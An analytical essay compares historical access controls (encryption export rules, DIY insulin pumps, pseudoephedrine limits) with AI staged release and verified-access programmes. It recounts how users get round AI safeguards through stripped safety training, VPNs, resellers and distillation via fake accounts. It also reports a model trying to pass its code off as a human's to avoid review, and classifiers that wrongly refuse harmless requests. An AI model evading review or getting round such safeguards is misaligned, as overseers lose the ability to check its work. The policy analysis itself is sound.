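Software companies made about half their sales abroad and didn't want to market and support two versions of each product. Netscape offered Americans a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but most Americans used the weaker version on its website because it was easier to get. Netscape kept that version weak because foreigners could download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace the encryption module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother. The export rules therefore weakened the encryption Americans used, even though they could legally use any kind.

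There were many alternatives. One company's survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But most were separate programs, less convenient than encryption built into a browser or word processor, and a government study that year found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. Some were also poor; the committee read the manual for a British product that accepted a one-character key.

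It is hard to say how much the controls slowed the spread of encryption. Few Americans used it either, which suggests many people weren't interested. The committee thought indifference and the controls probably both contributed. The United States is also a poor comparison group, since the controls had weakened the software sold there.

The controls were least effective against the most important targets, because major powers built their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable. But senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected interception to become harder in the long run anyway, and that one purpose of the controls was to delay this. The policy had some success as a delaying measure.

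The export restrictions on encryption ended gradually, under pressure from American companies that were losing sales. The government had already exempted banking products of any strength. The National Research Council recommended that the government promote encryption instead of holding it back, and Tech Monitor reported that the council advised making 56-bit products easy to export and continuing to raise the limit. In January 2000, eight and a half years after PGP appeared, new rules let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review.

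### Insulin pumps that patients automated

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and a wrong dose can be dangerous within hours. By the early 2010s many wore a sensor that measured their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump that delivered insulin, but they had to work out the doses themselves. An automated system uses software to read the sensor and adjust the pump. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell one.

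Some patients built their own automated insulin-dosing systems. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, had a working system by December 2014 and published the plans with two collaborators a few weeks later. The FDA approved the first commercial system that automated part of the dosing in September 2016. The approval requirement therefore delayed most patients by nearly two years, but those willing to assemble a system from instructions on the internet did not have to wait.

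Nobody keeps a register of people who use do-it-yourself insulin systems, but published estimates from around 2022 put the number above 10,000 worldwide, a small fraction of the millions of people with type 1 diabetes. Anyone could copy the software, but the hardware was harder to get. Early systems worked only with certain old pumps, which had a security flaw that let an outside device send them commands. Newer pumps lacked the flaw, so builders looked for old ones second-hand. The free AI agent OpenClaw often depends on a commercial AI model, much as this software depended on commercial pumps.

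For years the evidence came mostly from enthusiasts. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, one of the patient-built systems. Over six months, the share of time their blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 67 to 73 percent. The study had no control group, and the participants had chosen to use Loop and were already managing their diabetes well. Some of the researchers worked for Tidepool, a non-profit that was trying to bring a version of Loop to market.

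The CREATE trial in New Zealand was a much better test. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes it as a 24-week trial at four sites that randomly assigned people to either a patient-designed dosing program or a pump and sensor without full automation. Burnside and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. Among the 97 children and adults, time in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the patient-designed program and fell slightly in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

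*Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a smaller trial in which 20 adults used another patient-built system for four weeks. The results were also good, similar to those of commercial products. But a trial with medical staff on hand cannot show how safe a system is when someone builds it alone at home, and neither trial was large enough to detect rare accidents. The trial results also came years after the first patients had taken the risk, which would have been too late for them if the software had been dangerous.

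In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised insulin-dosing systems, after a report that one user had needed treatment for an insulin overdose. It did not try to stop individuals from building systems for themselves. It also created a route that year for approving pumps and dosing software separately, so that products from different companies could work together. The FDA cleared Tidepool's version of Loop in January 2023. Patients can still build the unofficial versions, but they can now also choose from several approved systems.

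### Cold medicines and methamphetamine

Illicit producers usually make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, and manufacturing either chemical takes a large industrial plant. Pseudoephedrine is also a common decongestant in cold tablets. The US government could therefore control sales by bulk suppliers or at the pharmacy counter, and over the years it tried both.

In 1995, federal agents shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Producers then found other sources. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and most of the other measures were close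 to their earlier levels within 18 months.

Pharmacies were one of those other sources. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the chemicals, and a federal law followed in 2006. The rules limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most states also required identification, and many required a log of buyers.

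States adopted the rules at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared the change in the number of methamphetamine labs found in each state with the change in other states during the same months. Police were already finding fewer labs across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the rules' effect.

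The rules cut the number of labs in a state by an estimated 36 percent. Labs that could make between two and eight ounces at a time fell by 54 percent, and the largest labs fell by 22 percent, though the estimate for the largest labs could be due to chance. Because small labs closed more often than large ones, production capacity fell by only about 26 percent. These figures count only labs that police discovered, so if the sales logs helped police find labs, the true decline was larger.

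People who used methamphetamine seem hardly to have noticed. The researchers found no clear change in price, in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients, or in drug arrests. Purity may even have risen slightly. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that small and medium domestic labs supplied about 35 percent of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States in 2004. If a quarter of that disappeared, the loss was about 9 percent of the total, and imports from Mexico were growing.

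The rules still did some good by curbing home labs, which can catch fire and leave toxic waste behind, but even this gain shrank. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013), GAO found that lab incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s and then started to rise again. Part of the reason for the rise was "smurfing", in which several people each buy a legal amount and then pool their purchases.

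### What made the difference

The table compares the cases. Workplace technology and methamphetamine each have two rows because the gate was in a different place each time.

| Case | Where the gate was | Could users copy what it controlled? | Whom it delayed, and for how long | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Central computing department | The software, but not the machines | Most office users until about 1980; far fewer by 1985 | Controls on networks and shared data |
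| Private smartphones | Employer's choice of device | No, but many staff already owned one | Staff who followed the rules, for a few years | Secure apps, remote erasure, data kept on servers |
| Strong encryption | Export licence | Yes | Ordinary users of American software, for much of the 1990s | One government review before export |
| Automated insulin pumps | FDA approval | The software, but not the pumps | Patients who did not build their own, for nearly two years | Approved systems, alongside home-built ones |
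| Methamphetamine, 1995 | Bulk chemical suppliers | No | Producers and users, for 4 to 18 months | Later limits on other sources |
| Methamphetamine, 2004–06 | Pharmacy counter | No | Small producers; no measurable delay for users | Nothing; the rules remain |

In these cases, whether people could copy a technology doesn't explain whether controls on it worked. Export controls slowed the spread of encryption even though anyone could copy PGP. Nobody could copy pseudoephedrine at home, but restricting it at the pharmacy had no visible effect on how much methamphetamine people used. Copying makes it nearly impossible to stop a determined person, but it matters less for everyone else, who mostly use whatever comes with their software.

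Substitutes explain more, as long as we consider who would use them. Imported methamphetamine was a good substitute for people who had bought from a local lab. PGP was a good substitute for a programmer who cared about privacy, but not for an office worker who wanted the browser to handle encryption. This matters for premise 4, that substitutes arrive before a delay has achieved anything. A substitute that is hard to use may leave most of the delay intact if the harm requires millions of users, but it is enough to defeat the delay if the harm requires only one skilled person.

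Restrictions seem to end sooner when the people who want access have legitimate reasons. Accountants wanted spreadsheets, companies wanted secure communications and patients wanted better control of their blood sugar. Officials found it hard to keep refusing them, and a whole industry supported the demand for encryption. People who make methamphetamine have no such support, and the pharmacy rules are still in force. These cases support premise 5, that developers and governments won't keep access restricted, but only for things that many respectable people want.

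A restriction can be easier to maintain when people have a legal way to get the restricted product. People with colds can still buy pseudoephedrine by showing identification, so they have little reason to campaign against the rules. The banking exemption gave strong encryption to the customers with the best claim to it, much as verified access does with AI. But people can abuse legal access, as the smurfing groups did to buy pseudoephedrine.

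The gate's position may matter more than any of this. The largest effects came from gates that most of the supply had to pass through: two chemical suppliers in 1995, and a few American software companies in the case of encryption. Gates close to the individual buyer, such as the computing department and the pharmacy counter, were easier to get around. This is only a hypothesis, because there are few cases, several explanations would fit them equally well, and only the methamphetamine studies measured a gate's effect. CREATE was a randomised trial of the dosing software, so it cannot show whether the FDA was right to make patients wait.

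These cases are also a biased sample, because controls that work quietly get much less attention. People remember PGP because the government fought it and lost. Adobe's Photoshop has blocked users from opening scans of many banknotes since 2003, and most of its users have probably never noticed. It is hard to know how much counterfeiting this has prevented, which is partly why such controls rarely appear in histories of technology.

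Judgments of an intervention also depend on when its effects are assessed. The methamphetamine crackdown produced a delay of several months, during which fewer people ended up in hospital. An observer would have called it a triumph in late 1995 but a failure two years later.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is that a developer can withdraw a hosted AI model, even after millions of people use it. Zimmermann could not recall PGP, and no computing department could make VisiCalc stop working. Premise 6, that nothing is left to gate once everyone has the model, therefore fits PGP far better than it fits a hosted chatbot, though open-weight models are much closer to PGP.

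In this respect a hosted model is more like pseudoephedrine. Its users need the developer's servers for every request, just as methamphetamine producers need more of the chemical for every batch. A control on something people need repeatedly can start late and still have an effect, as the state rules did on home labs. The comparison doesn't hold for someone who needs only one answer.

In the office cases, the restrictions came from the buyer's institution. Computer makers wanted to sell as many machines as possible and had no reason to hold anything back, so these cases are evidence about premise 2, that staged deployment needs institutions as its checkpoint, but not about restrictions set by developers. They may also make institutions look stronger than they are now. In 1985 an employee had to retype the company's figures into a personal computer, which gave the central department some power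 over what happened next, whereas an employee today can paste a whole report into a chatbot in seconds.

Encryption was easier to replicate than a leading AI model is. The mathematics was public, and a good programmer could turn it into working software, whereas training a leading model takes so much computing power that far fewer groups can do it. AI developers may therefore be able to restrict access more effectively than the US government could in 1991, but they may also have less time to do so. The US government had most of a decade to use its export controls, while open-weight models probably trail the leading ones by no more than a year.

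The insulin case is the most encouraging and perhaps the least applicable to AI. Patients who built their own systems mostly risked their own health, which gave the FDA good reason to be lenient. They were also few, highly motivated and in close touch with one another. A regulator could not be as lenient with an AI model that might help one user harm thousands of people.

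## How staged release and access controls work, and where the gate sits

The historical controls seemed to work best where most of the supply had to pass through them. With a hosted AI model, all use passes through the servers that run it, whether from a private or a company account. Premise 2, that staged deployment needs institutions as its checkpoint, leaves out those servers. The user's institution is only one of four places for a gate, along with the model's weights, the developer's accounts and interface, and the products other companies build on the model.

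### Four places for a gate

| Where the gate is | What the gatekeeper can see | What it can refuse | What it can take back | Does a private user bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | At most, who obtains a copy | The copy | Nothing, once the weights are public | No, while the weights stay private |
| Developer's accounts and interface | The account and, usually, each request | A user, a task or a single request | Access, for one user or for everyone | No |
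| Product built on the model | Its own users and what they do in the product | Users, features or requests | Access through that product | Yes, by using a different product |
| User's institution | Staff, their jobs and activity on work systems | Purchases, software and connections to its data | Company accounts and connections | Yes |

A gate at the weights controls who gets a copy of the model. Once the weights are public, people can also remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the modified copies in circulation.

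Keeping the weights private makes the other gates possible, but only if nobody steals the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5 model says a determined and well-resourced state has "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

On its own interface, the developer may see more of what an employee does through a private account than of what colleagues do through a company account, because some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI does not keep their requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access to its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, particularly when customers use the models through another company's platform, because OpenAI then knows less about the user and the purpose.

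The maker of a product built on a model knows more than the model's developer about the setting in which it is used. A hospital records system, for example, records which patients a doctor is treating. But the developer's restrictions still apply. Outside companies usually connect to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. If Anthropic's safeguards flag a request, the API by default blocks it and returns a reason, and the product's maker can arrange for a weaker model to answer instead. A user who switches from the product to a public chatbot is subject to the chatbot's rules instead of the product's.

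Some vendors have more permissive access than the public. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security companies building OpenAI's specialised models into their own products, and OpenAI offers them help with safeguards and controls. Customers lose this access if they stop using the product, and OpenAI depends partly on the vendor to notice misuse while they are using it.

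The institution is usually the best judge of whether a particular use is appropriate. A school knows whether a teacher may upload a pupil's records, and a bank knows whether it hired someone to test its defences. User-led diffusion bypasses the institution's access controls for anything a person can do with a phone and a private account, but it does not bypass the developer's controls, which also cover private accounts. Premise 2 is therefore wrong about who may use a model and which tasks the model will do for them. It is closer to the truth about uses that are harmless in one office and improper in another, because the developer seldom knows which office a request comes from.

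Theories of AI release have mostly dealt with the developer's choices. Shevlane's structured access puts the gate at the interface. Solaiman's gradient orders the options by how much control the developer gives up, from fully closed, through staged release, hosted access and API access, to downloadable and fully open models. MAIAM objects that both approaches leave the decision to the developer, and proposes that regulators decide who may use which class of system. Regulators could still rely on the developer's servers to enforce their decisions.

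### From internal use to open weights

A complete staged release would have five steps, though few models go through them all. The first is internal use, during which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively and recorded its faults, including an attempt to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Outside testers, among them the evaluation organisation METR and the UK AI Security Institute, also examined the model before its release. Because only staff and these testers had access, a fault could still delay all the later steps.

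The developer then admits selected partners. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first organisations in its programme, which range from open-source security teams to large enterprises. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a similar early-access scheme for organisations that protect important software. When the group is small, the developer can choose each member and ask what it found.

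The next step gives access to verified individuals. The developer can no longer interview everyone, so it automates the checks. This is the first step at which a worker can get access without going through an employer. General release with safeguards then opens the model to people whose identity the developer may hardly know, so the developer has to judge each request mostly by its wording and the account's history.

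Publishing the weights is the last step and the only one a developer cannot reverse. At earlier steps, a developer can still withdraw access. Anthropic suspended access to two models after a government directive in June 2026, including one already on general release, and later restored both.

### GPT-2: a gate at the weights

OpenAI's *Better Language Models* announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and published a version with 124 million parameters instead. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. Users could download each version, so OpenAI's only control over the model was when to publish the next size.

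OpenAI used the time to commission research. Four universities and institutes studied how readily people believed GPT-2's text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI also wrote a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with such partners.

Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was less than a third of the one before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model in November. The 774-million version, which was almost as convincing, had been public since August.

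Other developers were catching up in the meantime. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers cooperated. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of its text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own. But Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest.

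CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a replica of GPT-2 and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. Leahy later decided against it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University did release the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

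OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, to give other developers a complete test case. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a language model without a release. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the intention was admirable but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

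The absence of misuse is hard to interpret, because it fits both a delay that worked and a model that was never very dangerous. GPT-2 does show that a developer can gain several months for research by holding back weights. It provides little evidence about user-led diffusion, because ordinary users did nothing to shorten the delay. The people who got round it were researchers with the skill and computing power to train a large model.

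### Trusted Access for Cyber: a gate at the account

In February 2026 OpenAI began a programme of verified access for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or an attacker who wants to break in. Both could use the same words, so OpenAI bases access on who is asking.

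According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals can seek access by verifying their identity on a web page, and companies can request it for their teams. Willison (2026) adds that individuals submit a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes. A security worker can therefore apply even if their employer has bought nothing, and OpenAI can still check the applicant.

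By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everybody had the ordinary GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with looser ones, and a smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on a published flaw in a common web-programming tool. The ordinary version refused to write code that exploits the flaw and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With verified access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack, after testing it on a local copy.

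OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary model, so the top access level mainly widened what users were allowed to ask for. Even verified users were supposed to be refused help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into someone else's systems.

OpenAI now offers this access in two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen requests to the general model. Daybreak Red provides the specialised models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0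 percent.

The small difference between the first two figures shows that the general model has two layers of protection, since removing the filters still leaves the refusals it learned in training. Blue may still be useful for the more routine defensive work OpenAI intends it for, which this test did not cover. The 95 percent figure measures how much an attacker would gain by getting through the gate, not how well the gate separates defenders from attackers.

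The checks have become stricter as access has expanded. OpenAI uses identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations, and since September 1 it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. The keys protect against the use of stolen passwords. However, an identity document doesn't prove that a client has authorised the work, and a freelance tester with a genuine passport could lie about that. An employer could confirm a tester's job and report when the tester leaves, so institutions can improve this gate, although it works without them.

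In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. By September the programme included thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The two counts use different units, and neither shows how many people joined on their own rather than through an employer. Individuals may also have less access to Red, the higher tier. OpenAI opened both tiers to approved individuals in August, but its September description of Red mentions only approved organisations.

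### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two levels of access

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and at first only the partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Both cost the same per request, so customers could not get the version with fewer safeguards by paying more.

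Fable 5's safeguards depend on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which may help or refuse. Fable 5 still answers ordinary requests, such as drafting a contract. Because of this fallback, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

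The design lets Anthropic lift safeguards separately for each subject. Glasswing partners got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer biology and chemistry questions but keep the cybersecurity safeguards. With a single list of trusted users, each group would have received dangerous capabilities it did not need.

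Anthropic chose broad classifiers so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, with access control replacing part of the delay. In April it had given an earlier model of this class only to selected organisations, because it said it needed stronger safeguards before a general release. By June it judged the safeguards strong enough, though it expected them to catch harmless requests as well. Some of the staging was unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it, because it was unsure whether it had enough computing capacity.

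Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised how Anthropic originally treated people working on advanced language models. Fable 5 would have given them deliberately weakened help without telling them, rather than passing their requests to Opus. This was harder to defend than the other safeguards because users who know about a refusal can complain, apply for verified access or go elsewhere, but may trust a worse answer if they don't know it was weakened. Within two days Anthropic had changed the safeguard to the same fallback as the others.

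### Doctors without their hospitals

Medicine has an official register of practitioners, which computer security lacks. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, gives full free access to American clinicians who verify their status, typically with a National Provider Identifier, a number the US government assigns to health professionals and organisations. A doctor can use the service before their hospital has decided whether to buy one.

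The gate also has a commercial purpose, since OpenEvidence earns money from advertisers who want to reach doctors. Its reliability depends on whether the number belongs to the person entering it, and anyone can look up a real doctor's number in the government's searchable directory of identifiers. A service controlling access to something dangerous would also need proof that the applicant was that doctor, and a check that their licence was current, because the identifier is not a licence to practise.

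### What verification costs

Verification takes away some privacy. Individual applicants to OpenAI's programme hand over identity documents, and organisations give details of their professional use in the *Request Daybreak Access* form. Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, even when it comes from business customers or through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train on these data and to log every time staff view them. Retention helps it find attacks spread over many requests, none of them suspicious alone. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their test questions from Fable 5 because of the rule, so the public learned less about the model.

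Wrongful refusals result from the rarity of attacks as much as from poor design. Suppose a million requests include 100 from attackers, and a classifier flags 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in a hundred is malicious. Verifying and exempting the people who sent half of the harmless requests would prevent about 5,000 of these errors. The gain disappears if attackers can pass the verification too.

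Anthropic's early data showed that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5's sessions triggered a fallback, but the fallbacks were not spread evenly across users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist could encounter the safeguard all day while a lawyer might never see it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders were also getting high refusal rates from several companies' models. Verifying users did not always solve this problem. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3 percent, although its users had already passed the checks.

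Developers can reduce these errors without giving more people access. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later Claude Opus 5 sends cybersecurity requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does. Opus 5 uses a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious ones on for further checking. But Anthropic also deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so the model may have had fewer risky capabilities to guard.

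Verified access also excludes people, and small organisations are the most likely to miss out. A bank has lawyers to complete the application and a security team to use the access, but a village water company may have neither, even though attackers can reach it too. OpenAI evidently recognises the problem. In September it committed to spend $1 billion over about six months on subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources.

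The subsidy began in the United States, with partner countries to follow. Foreign users can be at a disadvantage even where a programme accepts them, because their documents may be harder to check and their professional registers may not be on the developer's list. Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, which foreign defenders do not elect. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that defenders cannot safely rely on a few leading AI companies for access, so open-weight models matter too. Both defenders and attackers can use open-weight models without anyone's approval.

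## How often users get round access controls

Premise 3 holds that where the developer controls access, users get round the controls. People who argue this often conflate three claims. The first is that some people get through, which is true of almost any control and proves little. The second is that most of the people who want to get through do so. The third is that the people it is most important to stop get through. The second and third can each be true without the other. A block could stop a million curious users and still let in a foreign intelligence service, or it could let in thousands of students who want help with their English and stop everyone dangerous.

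Leakage is also hard to measure. Calculating the success rate requires knowing how many people tried to get round the controls as well as how many succeeded, and people who try once and give up leave few traces.

### Blocked countries

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares 1,786 Italian programmers with 6,407 in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile were about half as likely as expected to publish a new version of their software, but the difference disappeared after that.

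The halving is less certain than it sounds, because only about 2.4 percent of these programmers published a new version on an average day, and three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think output recovered because programmers found ways round the ban. Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban, then fell back. Use of one part of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about a tenth. But according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so some programmers may have switched to it.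 The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Many Italians evidently looked for a way to get access, but nobody observed how many succeeded. They had also just lost a tool they were using, which probably gave them more reason to try than people have with a new model they have never used.

A longer restriction provides better evidence. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of its use in preprints, papers that scientists post online before formal publication. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts and trained a program to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries where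 ChatGPT was available.

In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot, Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in estimated use between countries with and without access. But over the whole period to March 2024, estimated use in biology and medicine was 7.9 percentage points higher in the countries without access. In a second collection, which included computer science, mathematics and physics, it was 2.2 points higher.

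One explanation is that scientists who don't normally write in English have more to gain from a chatbot that polishes their English. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the comparison among Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about 2 points higher in the countries where access was blocked.

The block did not make ChatGPT rare among Chinese scientists. It may still have reduced use, because demand in China could have been higher than in the Asian countries used for comparison. The program also estimated use from the wording of abstracts and could not tell one chatbot from another, so it may have counted use of the chatbots that Chinese companies began offering to the general public at the end of August 2023. Polishing an abstract takes only one short exchange. A scientist who had slow, unreliable access, or who had a colleague with an account, could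 manage that but might not be able to use the model all day.

### Resold access

Resellers sell access to models through their own accounts, often to customers in countries that developers block. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from two leading AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects whose public code used a language model through a paid connection. Of these, 21 (23 percent) went through an unofficial reseller. A wider search for the same resellers identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

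OpenAI tightened its blocks in July 2024 after it kept detecting traffic from China, but resellers still advertised GPT-5, which came out more than a year later.

Some resellers' customers probably got a different model from the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. The method was right 96 percent of the time on models whose identity they knew. For 11 of the 24 models tested at the resellers, it did not find a match with the advertised model.

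Of the 18 offers for OpenAI or Google models, only three appeared to supply another developer's model. In most of the other cases that failed the identity test, the reseller seemed to have supplied a different model from the right company. But two of the three resellers offering GPT-5, the most advanced OpenAI model in the test, appeared to be supplying a far smaller open-weight model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, yet it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent when accessed through Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be genuine from every reseller that offered it.

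The number of people who buy resold access is therefore an upper limit on how many get the real model that way. The services are also unstable. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, and individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17.

All the models in this audit were on general release, so a reseller could replace any accounts it lost. Resale should be harder when every account belongs to a verified person, because the reseller would need another real identity to replace each banned account, but nobody seems to have tested this.

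### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors also use unauthorised access for distillation, training their own models on the answers they collect. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

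In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to obtain nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, out of nearly 200 million across five campaigns, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Part of this increase could be older traffic that Anthropic had only just recognised.

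Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for tighter controls on selling them chips, so it has reasons to emphasise the problem. But American security agencies have made similar accusations. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and describe copying as the core of their AI development. The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. If they are right, Fable 5's classifier against distillation did not prevent this.

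The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a competitor gained. A few thousand well-chosen answers may teach a model more than a million repetitive ones, and the companies also do their own research. Anthropic can close the accounts, but that does not remove what a model has already learned from Claude's answers.

The restricted models seem to have fared much better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers copying by seven Chinese labs, all of it aimed at models on general release. Anthropic had seen no attempt to copy Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. Copying on this scale takes a huge number of exchanges, which would be hard to hide among a few hundred known partners. A restricted first stage may therefore protect a model against copying even if a few unauthorised people get in, but only until its general release.

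### Leaks from restricted releases

A few unauthorised people apparently gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations in April 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group, who belonged to a private online forum, got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21.

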